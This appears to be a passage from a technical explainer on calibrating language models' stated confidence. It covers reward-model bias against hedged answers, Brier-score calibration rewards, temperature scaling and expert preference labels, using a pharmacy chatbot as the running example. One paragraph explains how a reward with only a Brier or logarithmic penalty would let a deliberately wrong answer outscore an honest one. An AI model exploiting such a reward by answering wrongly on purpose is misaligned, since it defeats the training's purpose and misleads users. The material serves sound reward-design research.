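| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
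| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Both fixes helped, though errors remained very large on the two harder tests. The table also contradicts the paper's claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. On this model, ordinary PPO lowered ECE relative to the starting model in 9 of 12 comparisons, while on the other model, Mistral-7B, it mostly raised ECE slightly.

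ECE probably fell because the model got more answers right while its stated confidence stayed close to 100%. On grade-school maths with written reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. Both before and after PPO, accuracy and ECE add up to about 100%, as they would if the model's stated confidence were always close to 100%. A lower ECE after tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence has become a better guide to whether its answers are right.

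Leng and colleagues also added the first fix to DPO. On Mistral-7B, this cut ECE by more than half on everyday reasoning. They claim the same for professional knowledge, but their figures show a fall of about 40%. On science questions with direct answers, ECE rose slightly.

#### The bias in newer reward models

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Three of the five came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, so its mix of human checks and AI labelling did not remove the bias.

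To reduce the penalty for hedging, Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal activity on hedged answers and on direct ones, take the difference, and remove that component before the model calculates a score. This greatly reduced the penalty and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Removing a similar component for stated confidence had mixed results. On one Skywork model, the correlation between the confidence level the reward model favoured and whether its choice was right rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but on another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component avoided that loss, so a developer needs some checked answers to choose how much to remove. The study mostly used questions with verifiable answers and didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models.

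Correcting a bias toward long answers can also affect hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty removes the hedges that a correct but uncertain answer needs. It didn't test that explanation directly, and it used only one dataset, one reward model and one policy. Still, a developer whose pharmacists prefer short answers should check whether tuning has removed warnings of uncertainty as well as padding.

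### Rewarding calibration directly

If the developer knows whether each training answer is right, the reward can include the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q, and use the reward

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

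p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, p. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.7, a stated confidence of 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while 100% gives 0.40. An ordinary reward for correctness would average 0.7 in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to express doubt.

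Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets zero, the best possible score, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average. Some other proper scoring rules fail even with the correctness reward included. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

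Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed to create real uncertainty. They tested it on more such questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
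| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty, without further training, lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On other tasks, the calibration reward halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still high, so a chatbot calibrated on drug interactions could easily be overconfident about inheritance tax.

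*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) takes a simpler approach by penalizing wrong answers and letting the model abstain. If a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 3, the model would score best by answering only when its confidence was above 75%. This suits a chatbot that can refer patients to a pharmacist, but the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

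Both methods need a verdict on every answer the policy writes during training. Damani and colleagues got these verdicts by automatically comparing each answer with a known one. Pharmacists can't judge tens of thousands of answers by hand. They could write reference answers for a grader model to use, but the grader's mistakes would then affect the calibration.

A less demanding use of 200 expert verdicts is to correct the model's stated confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every stated confidence by the same number T, which the developer fits to the expert-checked answers. If T is 2, "95% sure" becomes "81% sure". One number is about as much as a developer can reliably fit to 200 answers. The correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

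### Graders that predict how votes split

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward to train grader models. A grader reads two answers and gives the probability that people would prefer the second. The paper compares two ways to use about 50,000 votes. One grader learned to imitate the share of votes for each answer, using 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The other was trained by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise.

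Collecting single votes on more pairs worked better than collecting ten votes on each of fewer pairs. With Gemma-2-9B, the average squared distance from the true vote share was 0.076 with single votes and 0.097 with ten. The training methods also differed, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the difference. But the result suggests that pharmacists training a grader of this kind should label different pairs instead of all labelling the same ones.

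The improvement in calibration is less clear. On Gemma, the best grader's ECE was 0.088, about the same as the untrained model's when it reasoned before answering (0.087) and slightly worse than temperature scaling (0.083). Its Brier score was 0.095, much better than their 0.145 and 0.122, partly because it predicted the majority choice more often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the trained grader was best on both measures.

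All the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers told to answer as randomly chosen personas. The grader therefore learned how one model's simulated people disagree, which may differ a lot from how pharmacists disagree. Li and colleagues also tested the grader on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each labelled, and it matched the majority choice 73% of the time. But they measured only agreement, so the test doesn't show whether the grader's probabilities match the way human votes split.

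### Do expert preferences improve calibration?

None of these studies shows that expert preference labels improve calibration. Damani's gains came from verified correctness and Li's from a model's votes. Leng's fixes come closest because they reduced calibration error using ordinary preference labels, but no study here compared expert labels with other labels.

Experts should help with a method like Leng's, because its loss is lowest when the extra reward for high confidence on a type of answer equals the log-odds that annotators choose that type. On the painkiller prompts in the running example, crowd workers choose the warning 40% of the time and pharmacists 80%. A reward model trained on the crowd's labels would therefore score the warning 0.41 points lower with high confidence than with low confidence, while one trained on the pharmacists' labels would score it 1.39 points higher.

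But a preference label doesn't show whether the chosen answer is right, so if both answers wrongly approve the ibuprofen, the loss rewards high confidence in whichever one the pharmacist picks. The developer can avoid this by also asking her whether each answer is right, then leaving out pairs in which both are wrong. She has already read both answers, so 200 pairs would give 400 verdicts for little extra effort.

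To measure what the experts add, the developer could use Leng's version of DPO to train three models on the same pairs, one each with expert, crowd and shuffled labels, then have other pharmacists check each model's answers to 200 new questions. If the difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, 200 questions are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.04. Damani's calibration reward improved the Brier score by 0.16 on its training task, so the test would easily detect an effect of that size. It could miss an effect below about 0.04, and a small effect is more likely if the expert and crowd labels differ on only a tenth of the pairs.
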